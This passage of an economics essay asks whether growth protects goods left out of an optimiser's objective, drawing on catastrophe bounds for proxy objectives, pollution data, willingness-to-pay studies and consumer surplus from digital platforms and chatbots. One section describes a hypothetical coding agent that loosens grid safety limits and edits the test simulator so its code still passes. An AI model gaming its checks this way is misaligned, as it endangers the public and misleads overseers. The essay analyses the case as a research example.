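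Whether growth protects a real good therefore depends on how much worse the good's worst state becomes as the optimiser grows more powerful. The ornamental pond's worst state probably doesn't change, since the pond can't get worse than an empty hole. But a more capable system can push a climate, a food supply or an electricity grid into worse states than a weaker one could.

### Fixed objectives and capable agents

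Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that this second kind of case is the normal one. Their model has no resource budget. A designer fixes an agent's objective before the agent learns anything about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy that scores highest. The objective is consequentialist, meaning that it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about.

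They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of uninformed agent. An agent with an uninformed policy acts without knowing anything about the world or what people want. A humanoid robot of this kind would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected result from such a policy is the *contemporary value*, which they treat as the designer's position before any AI is in use. An agent with an uninformed objective understands the world and pursues an arbitrary goal with great skill. The best expected result from such an objective is the *primordial value*, which they take to be close to zero. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set between these two values.

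Their main theorem gives the minimum information about human preferences that an objective must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first is roughly the number of bits needed to identify an acceptable outcome, which grows as such outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. This factor is included because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so needs a long list of acceptable alternatives. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

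The theorem also assumes that we can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other, and nothing about which outcomes are good from which are possible. The first assumption is false of people, who can judge a new kind of river pollution from what they think of the old kinds. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which outcomes come in groups of equal value. They argue that the bound stays large if outcomes in the same group tend to be possible or impossible together. This seems to be the weak point, because a group as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" contains some achievable outcome in almost any environment, and for such a group the second factor is close to 1.

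The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. If the safety threshold is 0.5, and the primordial term and the highest chance of attaining any one outcome are each one in a billion, the formula gives about 14 billion bits, which is less than two gigabytes. The bound reaches millions of terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are enormously rarer than in this example. Still, 14 billion bits is a lot to learn by asking people, since a choice between two options conveys at most one bit.

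Their example of a coding agent at an electricity company is persuasive without the formula. The company scores the agent on the number of power outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures look good, but a catastrophic blackout has become more likely. An agent that acted at random would have struggled to get a single change accepted.

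The case also shows how an optimiser can lower a floor that people thought they had raised. The company's protection was its safety limits and simulator, both software that the agent could edit. The company could forbid those two changes once it noticed them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Limited capability gives a better result. In a further theorem, Goldilocks' Law, the agent pays a penalty for moving away from the policies that an uninformed designer would consider best. A setting called optimisation pressure determines how much weight the proxy has relative to that penalty. If some of those policies are in fact better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than the contemporary value at some level of pressure. With light pressure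 the agent mostly behaves as it would have anyway, and even a crude proxy can tilt it towards the better of several ordinary options. Strong pressure makes it seek extreme outcomes, where the crude proxy no longer indicates which outcomes are better.

The theorem establishes only that some suitable proxy exists, not that a given proxy will work or how large the gain will be. A railway example from Cross and colleagues shows that even light optimisation pressure can lower human value. Two switches at a junction have four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The AI assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1. Suppose all four settings start out equally likely and optimisation shifts probability towards those the AI values more, using a standard exponential rule. Expected human value then falls with every increase in pressure,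 from 0.50 with no optimisation to 0.49 at a pressure of 1 and 0.26 at a pressure of 10, and approaches zero after that.

AI developers already limit pressure by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version of itself and by stopping training early, both of which Marklund and colleagues mention. In the race, these methods hold down r by keeping the agent's behaviour near what people did before. They probably hold down g too, since Marklund and colleagues point out that constraining a system's capability also limits how much value it can produce. A firm that relies on growth to pay for the river therefore has a reason to loosen the constraints that keep its AI from ruining the river.

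## Whether richer people pay to protect what was left out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people never respond to what the robot does. In practice, the residents of a town that has grown richer may want a cleaner river and have the money to get one. They can pay the firm to keep the water clean, vote for a council that builds its own treatment plant, or press for a law that limits the discharge.

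Each response changes the problem the firm's AI solves. If customers pay for clean water, the owners have a reason to add it to the AI's objective, where even a small weight can protect it once the budget is large. A legal limit raises the minimum water quality the AI must maintain. A council plant adds a second budget that the AI doesn't control. Growth could therefore protect an omitted attribute if richer people want it enough to act, even if the AI still pursues only its objective.

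### Why richer people may choose less of a good

Higher income lets people have more of everything, and economists call the resulting change in their choices the income effect. Growth also changes what people give up to get each good, and the resulting change in their choices is the cost effect. For example, if workers become four times as productive in factories, spending an hour on anything else means giving up four times as many factory goods as before.

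Suppose people divide their time between factory work, whose output is measured, and care for elderly parents, which is not. An hour yields the same amount of either, people value the two equally, and they spend half their time on each. Factory productivity then rises fourfold, while care takes as long as before. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is a constant σ, the best ratio of care time to factory time is now 4 to the power (1 − σ).

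| Elasticity of substitution | Share of time on care | Output (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 3.2 |

The income effect is the same in every row. If people became four times richer and could still buy care at the old price, they would want 2 units of it, four times what they had. The cost effect then cuts those 2 units to 2/3, 1/2 or 1/5, depending on the row, because care now costs four times as much output.

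As productivity rises, people give more time to care only when the elasticity is below 1. The losses that growth cannot make up for are therefore also the ones that richer people try hardest to prevent. But this holds only while people decide how to divide the time, because an AI that maximises output spends none on care in any row of the table. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the utility function used earlier for that case, the rise in productivity increases utility from 0.25 to 0.44 if people divide the time, but utility falls to zero if the AI does.

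In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described the rising cost of care, which became known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs the same four players and the same number of minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians will leave unless their pay keeps up with factory pay, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. "Disease" is slightly misleading, since the society can afford more concerts than before, though people may still choose fewer.

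AI could remove the cost effect or make it much larger. If AI also made care four times as productive, people would still divide their time equally and would get four times as much of both goods. Water treatment looks like a service that machines could make cheap. But if people want care from a person, such as time with their own daughter, each hour of it becomes more expensive as machines get better at everything else.

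### What happened to pollution

The best-known evidence that richer societies reduce their pollution is Grossman and Krueger's finding that pollution first rises and then falls as national income per head increases. Economists call this inverted U the environmental Kuznets curve. Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, traces it to their 1991 study of the North American Free Trade Agreement. Critics of the agreement said growth would damage Mexico's environment. Grossman and Krueger took pollution readings from monitoring sites in cities around the world and fitted a curve relating them to income per head, allowing for the type of site, the passage of time and trade. Sulphur dioxide and fine smoke peaked at about $4,000 to $5,000 a head, roughly Mexico's income at the time. By 1995 their work covered 14 measures of air and water quality, and Torras and Boyce report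 that 12 of them fitted the pattern.

Stern quotes an economist who wrote in 1992 that the best way to a decent environment in most countries, and probably the only one, "is to become rich". But the research behind the World Bank's report of that year, which made the curve famous, found mixed results. As incomes rose, more people had clean water and sanitation, and city air pollution followed the inverted U. Carbon dioxide and municipal waste per head kept rising, however, and river quality got worse, which contradicts Grossman and Krueger's results for rivers. One possible explanation is that people pay for clean tap water before they pay to clean up rivers.

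The curve also depends on whether researchers measure pollution in the air people breathe or a country's total emissions. Stern reports a 1994 study of emissions that found turning points between about $7,000 and $13,000, well above those for city air. As countries develop, industry and people eventually spread out from a few crowded cities. The air in those cities can then improve while the country's total emissions rise.

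Stern also raises econometric objections. The estimated turning points depend on which countries are included. For sulphur emissions, he and a colleague estimated a turning point of $9,000 in rich countries alone and over $100,000 in a wider sample. When economists reanalysed an updated version of Grossman and Krueger's data, small changes in the sample or the equation moved the turning points and sometimes removed them. Income and pollution also both drift over long periods, and series that drift can appear related by accident. In one test, researchers generated pairs of unrelated artificial series and still found an inverted U in 40 per cent of cases. It's also hard to separate the effect of income from the effect of time, since new technology and rules arrive while countries are getting richer.

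Stern's preferred method compares how fast pollution and income grew in each country over decades, and separately estimates how pollution would have changed if income had not grown. The results below are for a country at about average income, over periods that end between 2005 and 2010.

| Pollutant | Effect of 1 per cent more income per head | Income per head at the turning point | Yearly trend without growth |
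|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | +0.89% | $2.6 million | no clear trend |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions | +0.85% | $101,000 | −1.0% |
| Industrial greenhouse gases | +0.85% | none | −1.0% |
| Other greenhouse gases | +0.45% | none | −1.5% |
| Fine particles in the air | about zero | $7,000 | no clear trend |

Only fine particles have a turning point at an income that countries reach, and that estimate is imprecise. For the other pollutants, growth raises emissions at every realistic income, and any fall comes from whatever causes the trend in the last column.

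A calculation from Stern's estimates suggests that sulphur emissions per head fall only if income per head grows by less than about 1.2 per cent a year. At 3 per cent growth, emissions rise by about 1.6 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, they would rise by more than 7 per cent, if the relationship held that far outside the data. Stern explains the difference between countries in the same way. Rich economies grow slowly enough for clean-up to more than offset the effect of growth on emissions, while middle-income economies grow too fast for it to do so. AI-driven growth would put rich countries in the same position as those middle-income economies unless AI also speeds up clean-up.

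### How much of the fall was regulation

Stern reports that studies of why emissions change attribute most of the reduction to better techniques, especially those aimed at the pollutant itself, though nobody has a reliable percentage. Shifts towards cleaner industries usually contributed less, and moving dirty production abroad contributed little if anything. Techniques aimed at a pollutant cost money and seldom raise output, so firms mostly need an outside reason to adopt them.

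Sulphur dioxide is an easy case. Dancer, Miller and Burgess studied nine environmental pressures since 1960 in a 2026 preprint, *Developed economies are growing while reducing their environmental impacts*. According to Parrique's *A response to the Financial Times* (2026), they attribute the decoupling of sulphur emissions from GDP to easily enforced rules and fairly cheap filters. Parrique, who argues for degrowth, a planned reduction of production in rich countries, takes this as evidence that one success doesn't generalise. He is right that many pollutants have no cheap filter.

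The preprint is more favourable to growth on carbon. By Parrique's own account, it finds that carbon dioxide emissions fell in high-income countries as a group by about 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade, though over two-fifths of those countries didn't meet its test. According to the supplement by Dancer and colleagues, the carbon data count emissions where people consume the goods, so importing more from dirty factories could not alone explain the fall. The decline is slow, and these countries' total use of materials shows no clear fall, but Stern's picture of carbon from a decade earlier now looks too bleak for the richest countries.

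Even if regulation gets the credit, income may still matter, because voters may demand regulation when they can afford it. Some theoretical models assume that countries adopt no environmental policy until they reach a certain income. Stern notes that actual policies in developing countries contradict this assumption. Many poorer countries had also reduced the lead in their petrol by the early 1990s, around the time most rich ones had. Once somebody has developed a solution, other countries can adopt it without first becoming as rich as the inventor, so income alone doesn't explain when countries act.

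Standard models of the environmental Kuznets curve also assume that polluters already pay a price equal to the harm they do, which Stern finds implausible. Whether an omitted attribute would have such a price is the question here. Even with that price, in a common version of the theory, pollution rises as the economy grows if 1/s > η and falls if 1/s < η, where s measures how easily producers can replace pollution with other inputs and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. If both numbers stay constant, pollution always rises or always falls, so an inverted U requires at least one of them to change along the way.

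### How much more people say they would pay

Researchers also study demand through contingent valuation surveys, in which they describe a change, such as a cleaner lake, and ask people what they would pay for it. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 such studies. They estimate an income elasticity of about 0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.7. By that estimate, people with 10 per cent more income would pay about 6 per cent more for the same environmental benefit. Estimates for different benefits range from about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment to 0.9 for the spiritual and religious value of nature.

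So richer people would pay more money but a smaller share of their income. If the residents of the factory town became ten times richer, they would pay about 2.5 times as much for a given improvement in the water, at an elasticity of 0.4. Whether they buy more treatment depends on how its cost has changed. If treating a litre still takes the same quantity of goods, many projects that were once too expensive will become worthwhile. Fewer of them will if treatment relies on workers whose wages have also risen tenfold.

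Drupp and colleagues use a result that connects this to the care example. When the elasticity of substitution is constant, it equals 1 divided by the income elasticity of willingness to pay. An income elasticity of 0.6 therefore corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 1.7, between the second and third rows of the table. If environmental quality took time to provide, as care does, and factory productivity rose fourfold, people would cut the share of time they spent providing it from 50 to about 28 per cent. Across the confidence interval, the new share ranges from 20 to 36 per cent. On these numbers, the cost effect is the larger one for the average environmental good.

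The estimate is weaker evidence about extreme losses, because surveys mostly ask about modest changes to goods that still exist. An elasticity measured from those changes may not hold for a river that is nearly dead. The data also compare different groups of people, while the growth objection is about the same people as they get richer, and respondents never have to pay the amounts they say they would.

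A government can act on rising values without relying on private purchases by counting them when it decides on projects and rules. Drupp and colleagues calculate that the value of environmental services should rise by about 1.7 per cent a year relative to market goods. They get this figure by multiplying the income elasticity by the gap between the two growth rates. Official practice tends to assume a slower rise. Dutch guidance uses a default of 1 per cent, and the World Bank's 2021 wealth accounts held the value of forest services constant. Correcting for this over a hundred-year horizon raises the value of forest services by about 40 per cent.

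Under very fast growth, such errors would build up quickly. If market goods grew by 30 per cent a year while the river's services stayed flat, the same formula implies that the services' relative value would rise by 18 per cent a year, doubling in about four years. An agency still using figures set at the start of the decade would end up approving damage at a small fraction of the price that residents put on it.

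### Why people spend so much more on health

The income effect can be strong for health. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that standard assumptions about what people want imply an income elasticity of health spending well above 1. As people consume more, each further purchase adds less to their well-being, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in this way because it is another year in which to enjoy everything else. People therefore spend a growing share of their income on living longer.

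An invented example shows how much faster than income the value of a year of life can rise. Suppose a year's well-being is 2 − 1/c, where c is consumption. When c is 1, a year is worth 1 and consumption adds to well-being at a rate of 1 per unit, so an extra year is worth one unit of consumption. When c is 4, a year is worth 1.75 but consumption adds only 1/16 per unit, so an extra year is worth 28 units. A fourfold rise in income has raised the value of a year of life 28-fold.

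Spending has moved in the direction the theory predicts. In a 2013 research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Jones reports that American health spending rose from about 5 per cent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 per cent. The share also rose in every country with data in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He accepts that peculiarities of the American system explain part of the rise there. A larger share of spending can also overstate how much more of a good people get, because Baumol's effect raises its price. In the first row of the care table, spending on care rises from half of income to two-thirds, while the amount of care rises by only a third.

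Richer people are more likely to pay to protect their health than to protect a river, because a patient who pays for treatment receives most of the benefit and a large profession earns its living by supplying it. An omitted attribute can gain some of the same protection if its loss makes people ill. Sulphur dioxide damages the lungs, so the demand for cleaner air was partly a demand for health, and British appraisal rules have treated the health benefits of cutting pollution as rising in line with income. Higher incomes are therefore likely to do much more to protect a good whose loss would kill people than one whose loss would only sadden them.

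### Purchases as a steering signal

All of this evidence comes from economies where people did most of the work and made most of the decisions. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which no human takes part in production or management, and proposes that purchases could steer it. Buying something works like a vote for producing it. The automated economy would aim to maximise consumption, with each good weighted by its price.

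The mathematics comes from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. The economy consists of processes that turn some goods into others, and a production plan is feasible if it uses no good faster than nature and industry supply it. Some goods, such as engines that go straight into cars, are never sold to consumers on their own. McAllester sets their consumer price to zero, and the optimisation gives them a shadow price that reflects their use in production. A plan then meets the condition for an optimum exactly when, at some set of shadow prices, every running process breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. A central planner and competing, profit-seeking AI agents would meet the same condition, so handing production over to the agents need not, in itself, loosen consumers' control.

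This improves on a fixed proxy. If the town grows richer and wants more treated water, the price rises and production follows, even if nobody foresaw the change. McAllester points out that the system would have to keep measuring prices, because they change with what the economy produces.

But the river may have no price. Suppose that industry uses all of its clean water to dilute waste. None is left for consumers, so the consumer price is zero, and the shadow price reflects only how useful the water is for dilution. McAllester acknowledges that a plan can pass the test even when offering such a good to consumers would be an improvement. An economy that follows current prices could therefore settle in a state with no clean water for sale, and no price would show that people would have paid for it. If nobody had listed the river as a good, it would not have even a shadow price.

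Putting the river on the market would not fully solve this, because people share it. Suppose 1,000 households would each pay $50 a year for a clean river, and a treatment plant costs $20,000 a year. Together they value the plant at $50,000 a year, but no household would buy it alone, and each has a reason to let the others pay. A tax can fund the plant, or a discharge limit can make it unnecessary. This is one reason public rules figure so heavily in the history of cleaner air. Future residents will live beside the same river but can't pay to protect it today.

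Purchases can also be misleading. When the river becomes undrinkable, people buy bottled water, so the damage raises price-weighted consumption. It may be easier for an optimiser to change what people want than to supply what they wanted before, as in Christiano's account of corporations that end up manipulating their customers. McAllester warns that the objective may have weaknesses as the economy evolves, but doesn't identify them.

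Whether people pay for protection could easily depend more on who receives the income from AI than on how much of it there is. McAllester notes that rich people's purchases count for more in this system but sets the issue aside, suggesting that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. Stern makes a related point about forecasts based on the Kuznets curve. Most people earn less than the average, so an economy's average income can pass a turning point long before the typical person's does. If the firm's output rises tenfold but incomes downstream rise by only 50 per cent, then with an elasticity of 0.4, residents would pay only about 18 per cent more for cleaner water.

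Finally, people pay to prevent a loss only if they know about it. A survey respondent hears a description of the lake before naming a price, and anyone in a smoky city can see the smoke. The electricity company's customers in Marklund and colleagues' example have no such sign of the danger. They might pay a great deal for a safer grid, but they would have no reason to offer it before the blackout, because the outage figures keep improving until then.

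## How to count free digital goods and the attention they take

Measuring purchases also leaves out what people get without paying. GDP values goods at their market prices, so a free search engine or online map adds little to it, however useful. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) notes that the information sector made up about 4 to 5 per cent of GDP in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier. When people stop buying encyclopaedias and CDs because they can use Wikipedia and stream music, GDP can fall even though they have more to read and listen to.

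Economists measure the missing benefit as consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70 has a surplus of $30. If the shoes were free, the surplus would be the full $100.

Free services matter to the growth objection because the companies that run them mostly aim to increase advertising revenue or engagement (the time and activity users give the service), and neither target includes the users' surplus. If that surplus has grown anyway, technology can increase something valuable that the optimiser's objective leaves out.

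### Paying people to go without

Demand for a free service can't be estimated from its sales, so the researchers offered people money to give it up. In the summers of 2016 and 2017, they recruited a representative sample of American Facebook users and gave each person one choice between keeping Facebook and leaving it for a month in return for a stated sum, which ranged from $1 to $1,000. The share of people who refused each sum traces out a demand curve. The researchers carried out the choice for one in every 200 respondents, paying at the end of the month after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. Because any choice might be carried out, people had a reason to answer truthfully.

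The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the confidence intervals are too wide to show whether the value really fell. In a European laboratory, students wanted a median of €536 to go without WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and nothing for Twitter.

A larger survey collected 64,940 answers from American internet users about whether they would give up whole categories of service for a year. These choices were hypothetical.

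| Category | Median compensation for a year, 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $634 | $842 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 |
| Music | $140 | $168 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 |

All eight medians rose within a year, although the confidence intervals for the two years overlap in every category. The medians for search and email may be so high because many people need them for their jobs.

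Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, turn valuations like these into a measure of growth. GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) includes what new and free goods contribute to welfare. They estimate that counting Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that counting improvements in smartphones adds about 0.63 points. If an economy's official growth rate were 2 per cent, the smartphone figure alone would raise it to about 2.6 per cent. This substantial correction supports the growth objection, but it covers new and free goods. It would count the harm from a river that got dirtier over the same years only if somebody valued that loss too.

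### How firm the dollar figures are

The amounts depend heavily on the method. Facebook users in 2017 wanted $37.76 to give up Facebook for a month, or about $450 over a year, yet the figure in the broader survey for giving up all social media for a year was $322. The broader survey included people who hardly use social media, and only the Facebook users' choices could lead to real payments. The European students wanted more to give up WhatsApp for one month than the American median for giving up all messaging for three years.

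The gap is even larger between two ways of asking about the same loss. In another experiment, people repeatedly picked the best and worst from sets of options, including salary cuts. They ranked a year without search engines as worse than earning $500 less but not as bad as earning $1,000 less, while the table above gives $17,530 for the same loss. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers explain that the ranking method comes closer to measuring what people would pay for a service, which is usually less than what they would accept to lose it, and that people may resent the idea of paying for something they have always had free. Valuations from the two methods have a correlation of 0.911, so the order of the goods is much more reliable than the amounts.

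When people already have something, economists generally prefer to measure its value by the compensation they would need to give it up. But comparing a digital good with an environmental one requires the same measure for both. The surveys that Drupp and colleagues collected asked what people would pay for a cleaner lake, so comparing those answers with the $17,530 in compensation for search engines would heavily favour the search engines.

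Critics also object that people lose nothing by exaggerating their answers to hypothetical questions. The researchers reply that the change from year to year is still informative if people exaggerate by a similar amount each year, and that they used real payments for Facebook and in the laboratory. They concede that a few people with extreme valuations can distort the overall demand curve, and that nobody has yet confirmed that the errors along it cancel out over time.

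### What generative AI is worth to its users

The same method now gives estimates for AI chatbots. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026, while the estimated number of adult users grew from 99 million to 115 million. Multiplying the average by the number of users and by twelve months gives a yearly surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026.

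Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the first estimate of this surplus, which was $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four large suppliers. Worldwide consumer revenue for 2025 was an estimated $14.2 billion. Comparing that revenue with the 2026 surplus overstates the ratio because the market is growing so fast, but users clearly received far more value than they paid for.

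Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimates, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

The typical user's surplus is much smaller than the average. The median was $11.48 a month in March 2026, so half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for that amount or less. In July 2025 the median was about $3.40, although the paper also gives it as $2.27. About 12 per cent of users refused $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for around $60 of the $124.50 average. A small group of enthusiasts and heavy users therefore receives much of the total. The true average may be higher, because the calculation leaves out any value above $500.

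These answers are hypothetical too, and they come from an online panel whose members may be keener on technology than most people. The researchers partly corrected for this bias by taking the number of users from a separate survey. They also state that their total doesn't fully measure welfare, since it leaves out side effects such as addiction and gains or losses of expertise.

### The hours a service takes

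Users of a free service still give it their time, and attention is a fixed-stock good. A person who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week at any income. In 2018, according to figures in the 2019 paper, the average American spent 22.5 hours a week online, about a fifth of that time. Growth can make those hours more useful or enjoyable, but an app that gains an hour of someone's week takes it from something else. For a system that maximises engagement, the budget of users' time is therefore as fixed as the budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, whatever happens to GDP.

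Some digital goods save people time that they can spend on something else. A map can prevent a wrong turn, and a search engine can replace a trip to the library. But the owner of a video feed judges its success by whether people keep watching.

Subtracting the value of all this time from consumer surplus would count it twice. A woman who leaves Facebook gets her hours back, so the sum she asks for to leave already allows for whatever else she would do with them. But that sum is only as accurate as her judgement of the alternatives, and it doesn't include what her time is worth to others, such as a daughter who might want some of those hours.

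In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised experiment in which some users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the American midterm elections of 2018. Those users spent less time online overall, watched more television alone and saw more of their family and friends. They also reported higher well-being, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

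Several of these are plausible omitted attributes for a system that maximises engagement. Facebook had kept people better informed, but it had also reduced their time with family and made their politics more polarised. A single figure for surplus can't separate the good effects from the bad.

The experiment also casts doubt on the surplus figure. After four weeks off Facebook, people valued it less and continued to use it much less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. People may have misjudged life without Facebook, or a habit may have faded. If it was a habit, part of the value they first put on Facebook came from relieving a need that Facebook had created.

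This study also has limitations. Allcott and colleagues recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook, which may have attracted unusually active users. They ran the study in the weeks before an election, an odd time to measure news and polarisation. Participants knew they had left Facebook, so some of the rise in reported well-being may reflect what they expected to feel.

### Why people use a product they would pay to abolish

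When a person leaves Facebook for an experiment, their friends stay on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied how valuations would change if the friends left too, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). Their main samples were 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, all American college students.

Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for various payments, until the answers had narrowed the lowest payment the student would accept to a range of $20. A computer would then draw an offer at random. If the offer exceeded their minimum, students selected for the study would deactivate their accounts and receive the full offer, so overstating the minimum couldn't raise the payment and could make them miss an offer they would have accepted. The researchers then repeated the exercise for a campus-wide shutdown,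 which they told students would go ahead if two-thirds of the university signed up.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | want $55 | want $47 |
| The student leaves after the other participants have had a paid offer to leave | want $39 | want $37 |
| All participants leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

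In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to leave the app. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid more than those who did, $65 on average, and the average across users and non-users was $43. When students explained why they stayed on an app they wanted gone, they most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

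The first and last rows of the table are consistent because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. If a student's well-being is zero when nobody has TikTok, then on the average figures it is −$24 when the student and everyone else use it. Leaving alone makes the student $55 worse off, at −$79. The −$79 is calculated from the paper's framework and was not measured directly. A student who uses TikTok is therefore right to refuse a small payment to leave alone, and also to pay for nobody to have it.

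Studies that find a large surplus and studies that find harm can therefore both be correct. The usual measure, *individual consumer surplus*, assumes that other people's use stays the same. The measure that Bursztyn and colleagues prefer, *product market surplus*, compares the present with a situation where the product doesn't exist. The two are equal only if other people's use doesn't affect those who don't use the product. WhatsApp's €536 may partly reflect a similar effect, because the students who gave that figure explained it by how closely they coordinated with friends and family through the app. If they all moved to a rival service together, they might keep much of that value.

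The most serious objection is that no shutdown happened. The researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students anywhere, and they admit their wording came close to deception. In the Instagram wave, students put the chance of a shutdown at 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it likelier did not value the platform's existence more highly. These results make it harder to dismiss the answers as idle, though a student who sees a 45 per cent chance of paying may still choose differently from one who is certain to pay.

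Selection is another problem, since only 57 per cent of the TikTok users agreed to take part, and those who declined may have liked the app more. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who declined said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. So selection probably makes the trap look bigger than it is, but doesn't fully explain it.

The scales also differed, because students could express negative values only for the joint shutdown. To check whether this mattered, Bursztyn and colleagues assigned the lowest possible value, −$210, to everyone who would have left alone for nothing. The average for leaving alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. They also repeated the experiment with map apps, in case students disliked technology companies or other people's phone use in general. The payment students wanted was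 again lower for a joint shutdown, but it was still substantial.

The number of trapped users is uncertain. When asked directly, with no money involved, 33 per cent of TikTok users preferred a world without the app, while 60 per cent would have paid for a shutdown. For Instagram, however, more users preferred a world without the app (57 per cent) than would have paid for a shutdown (46 per cent). The results come from students and concern a four-week break, so they may not hold for older users or a permanent closure.

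Closing a platform might not return the hours to family and friends either. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed American ban on TikTok with the departure of a single user. People valued other social apps much more under the ban, when all of TikTok's users would be looking for an alternative. Some of the freed attention would probably go to another system that maximises engagement.

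### Value as a by-product of engagement

Free digital services support part of the growth objection. A company that aims at advertising revenue can produce large benefits that aren't part of its target and barely show up in GDP. This is probably because users can leave, so an engagement maximiser has to offer them something to keep them, just as the factory that needs clean water for its boilers has a reason to protect the river.

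That reason covers only what affects whether people stay, so it gives the company no cause to protect the daughter's evening with her mother, or a benefit that users would notice only after a month away. A platform can also keep its users by making life worse for people without it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, marking out anyone without an iPhone. In the TikTok figures, a feature that made quitting by oneself worse by $10 would raise the measured individual surplus from $55 to $65 without making any user better off. Individual surplus is itself a proxy, and optimising it could go wrong in the same way as optimising engagement.

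A large surplus is therefore good evidence that individuals would be worse off if they alone gave up a service, but weak evidence about any particular omitted attribute. In the recommender example, total utility recovered with a larger budget while diversity and community well-being stayed at zero. Finding out whether a real platform has harmed friendships or public knowledge requires measuring those things directly, as Allcott and colleagues did.

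The AI estimates don't settle this. Among the users surveyed in March 2026, 83 per cent used chatbots to find information and 22 per cent for self-expression, which includes small talk and relationships. This suggests that chatbots resemble maps more than TikTok. But the researchers asked people only about giving up the tools while everyone else kept them. An office worker might demand $200 to give up a chatbot for a month because it would be a real loss, or because colleagues who kept theirs would get ahead. Asking how much the worker would want if the whole office gave up chatbots too would help distinguish between these reasons.

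## How growth draws on land and ecosystems

The supply of land is fixed, and growth raises what people will pay to use it, which can leave less for purposes nobody pays for. In an example with invented numbers, a marsh beside the factory's river filters the water free of charge. The filtering is worth $15,000 a year to the town, but the marsh's owner receives none of that. A warehouse on the site would earn $10,000 a year in rent, but keeping the ground drained would cost $12,000 a year, so the owner leaves the marsh alone. If the firm's output doubles and warehouse rents double with it, draining the marsh earns the owner $8,000 a year, while the town loses filtering worth $15,000 a year.

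The marsh had survived only because destroying it didn't pay. Nobody needed to want it gone, and no objective had to change.

If the town paid the owner the full $15,000, the marsh would survive the doubling, but it might not survive further growth. Suppose rents and incomes reach ten times their original level while drainage costs stay the same. Draining the marsh would then earn $88,000 a year. At the income elasticity of about 0.6 that Drupp and colleagues estimated for environmental goods, residents would pay about four times as much as before, or $60,000. The owner would drain the marsh even if the town offered that full amount. Growth would then have failed to protect the marsh, although an economist might call draining it an efficient use of land.

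### Why rents rise when supply is fixed

When demand for shoes rises, manufacturers make more shoes, and the price falls back towards the cost of making them. Nobody can make more land this way, so extra demand raises its price. If a town always spends a tenth of its income on renting a fixed area of land, a tenfold rise in income raises rents tenfold. The economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that growth would therefore favour landlords.

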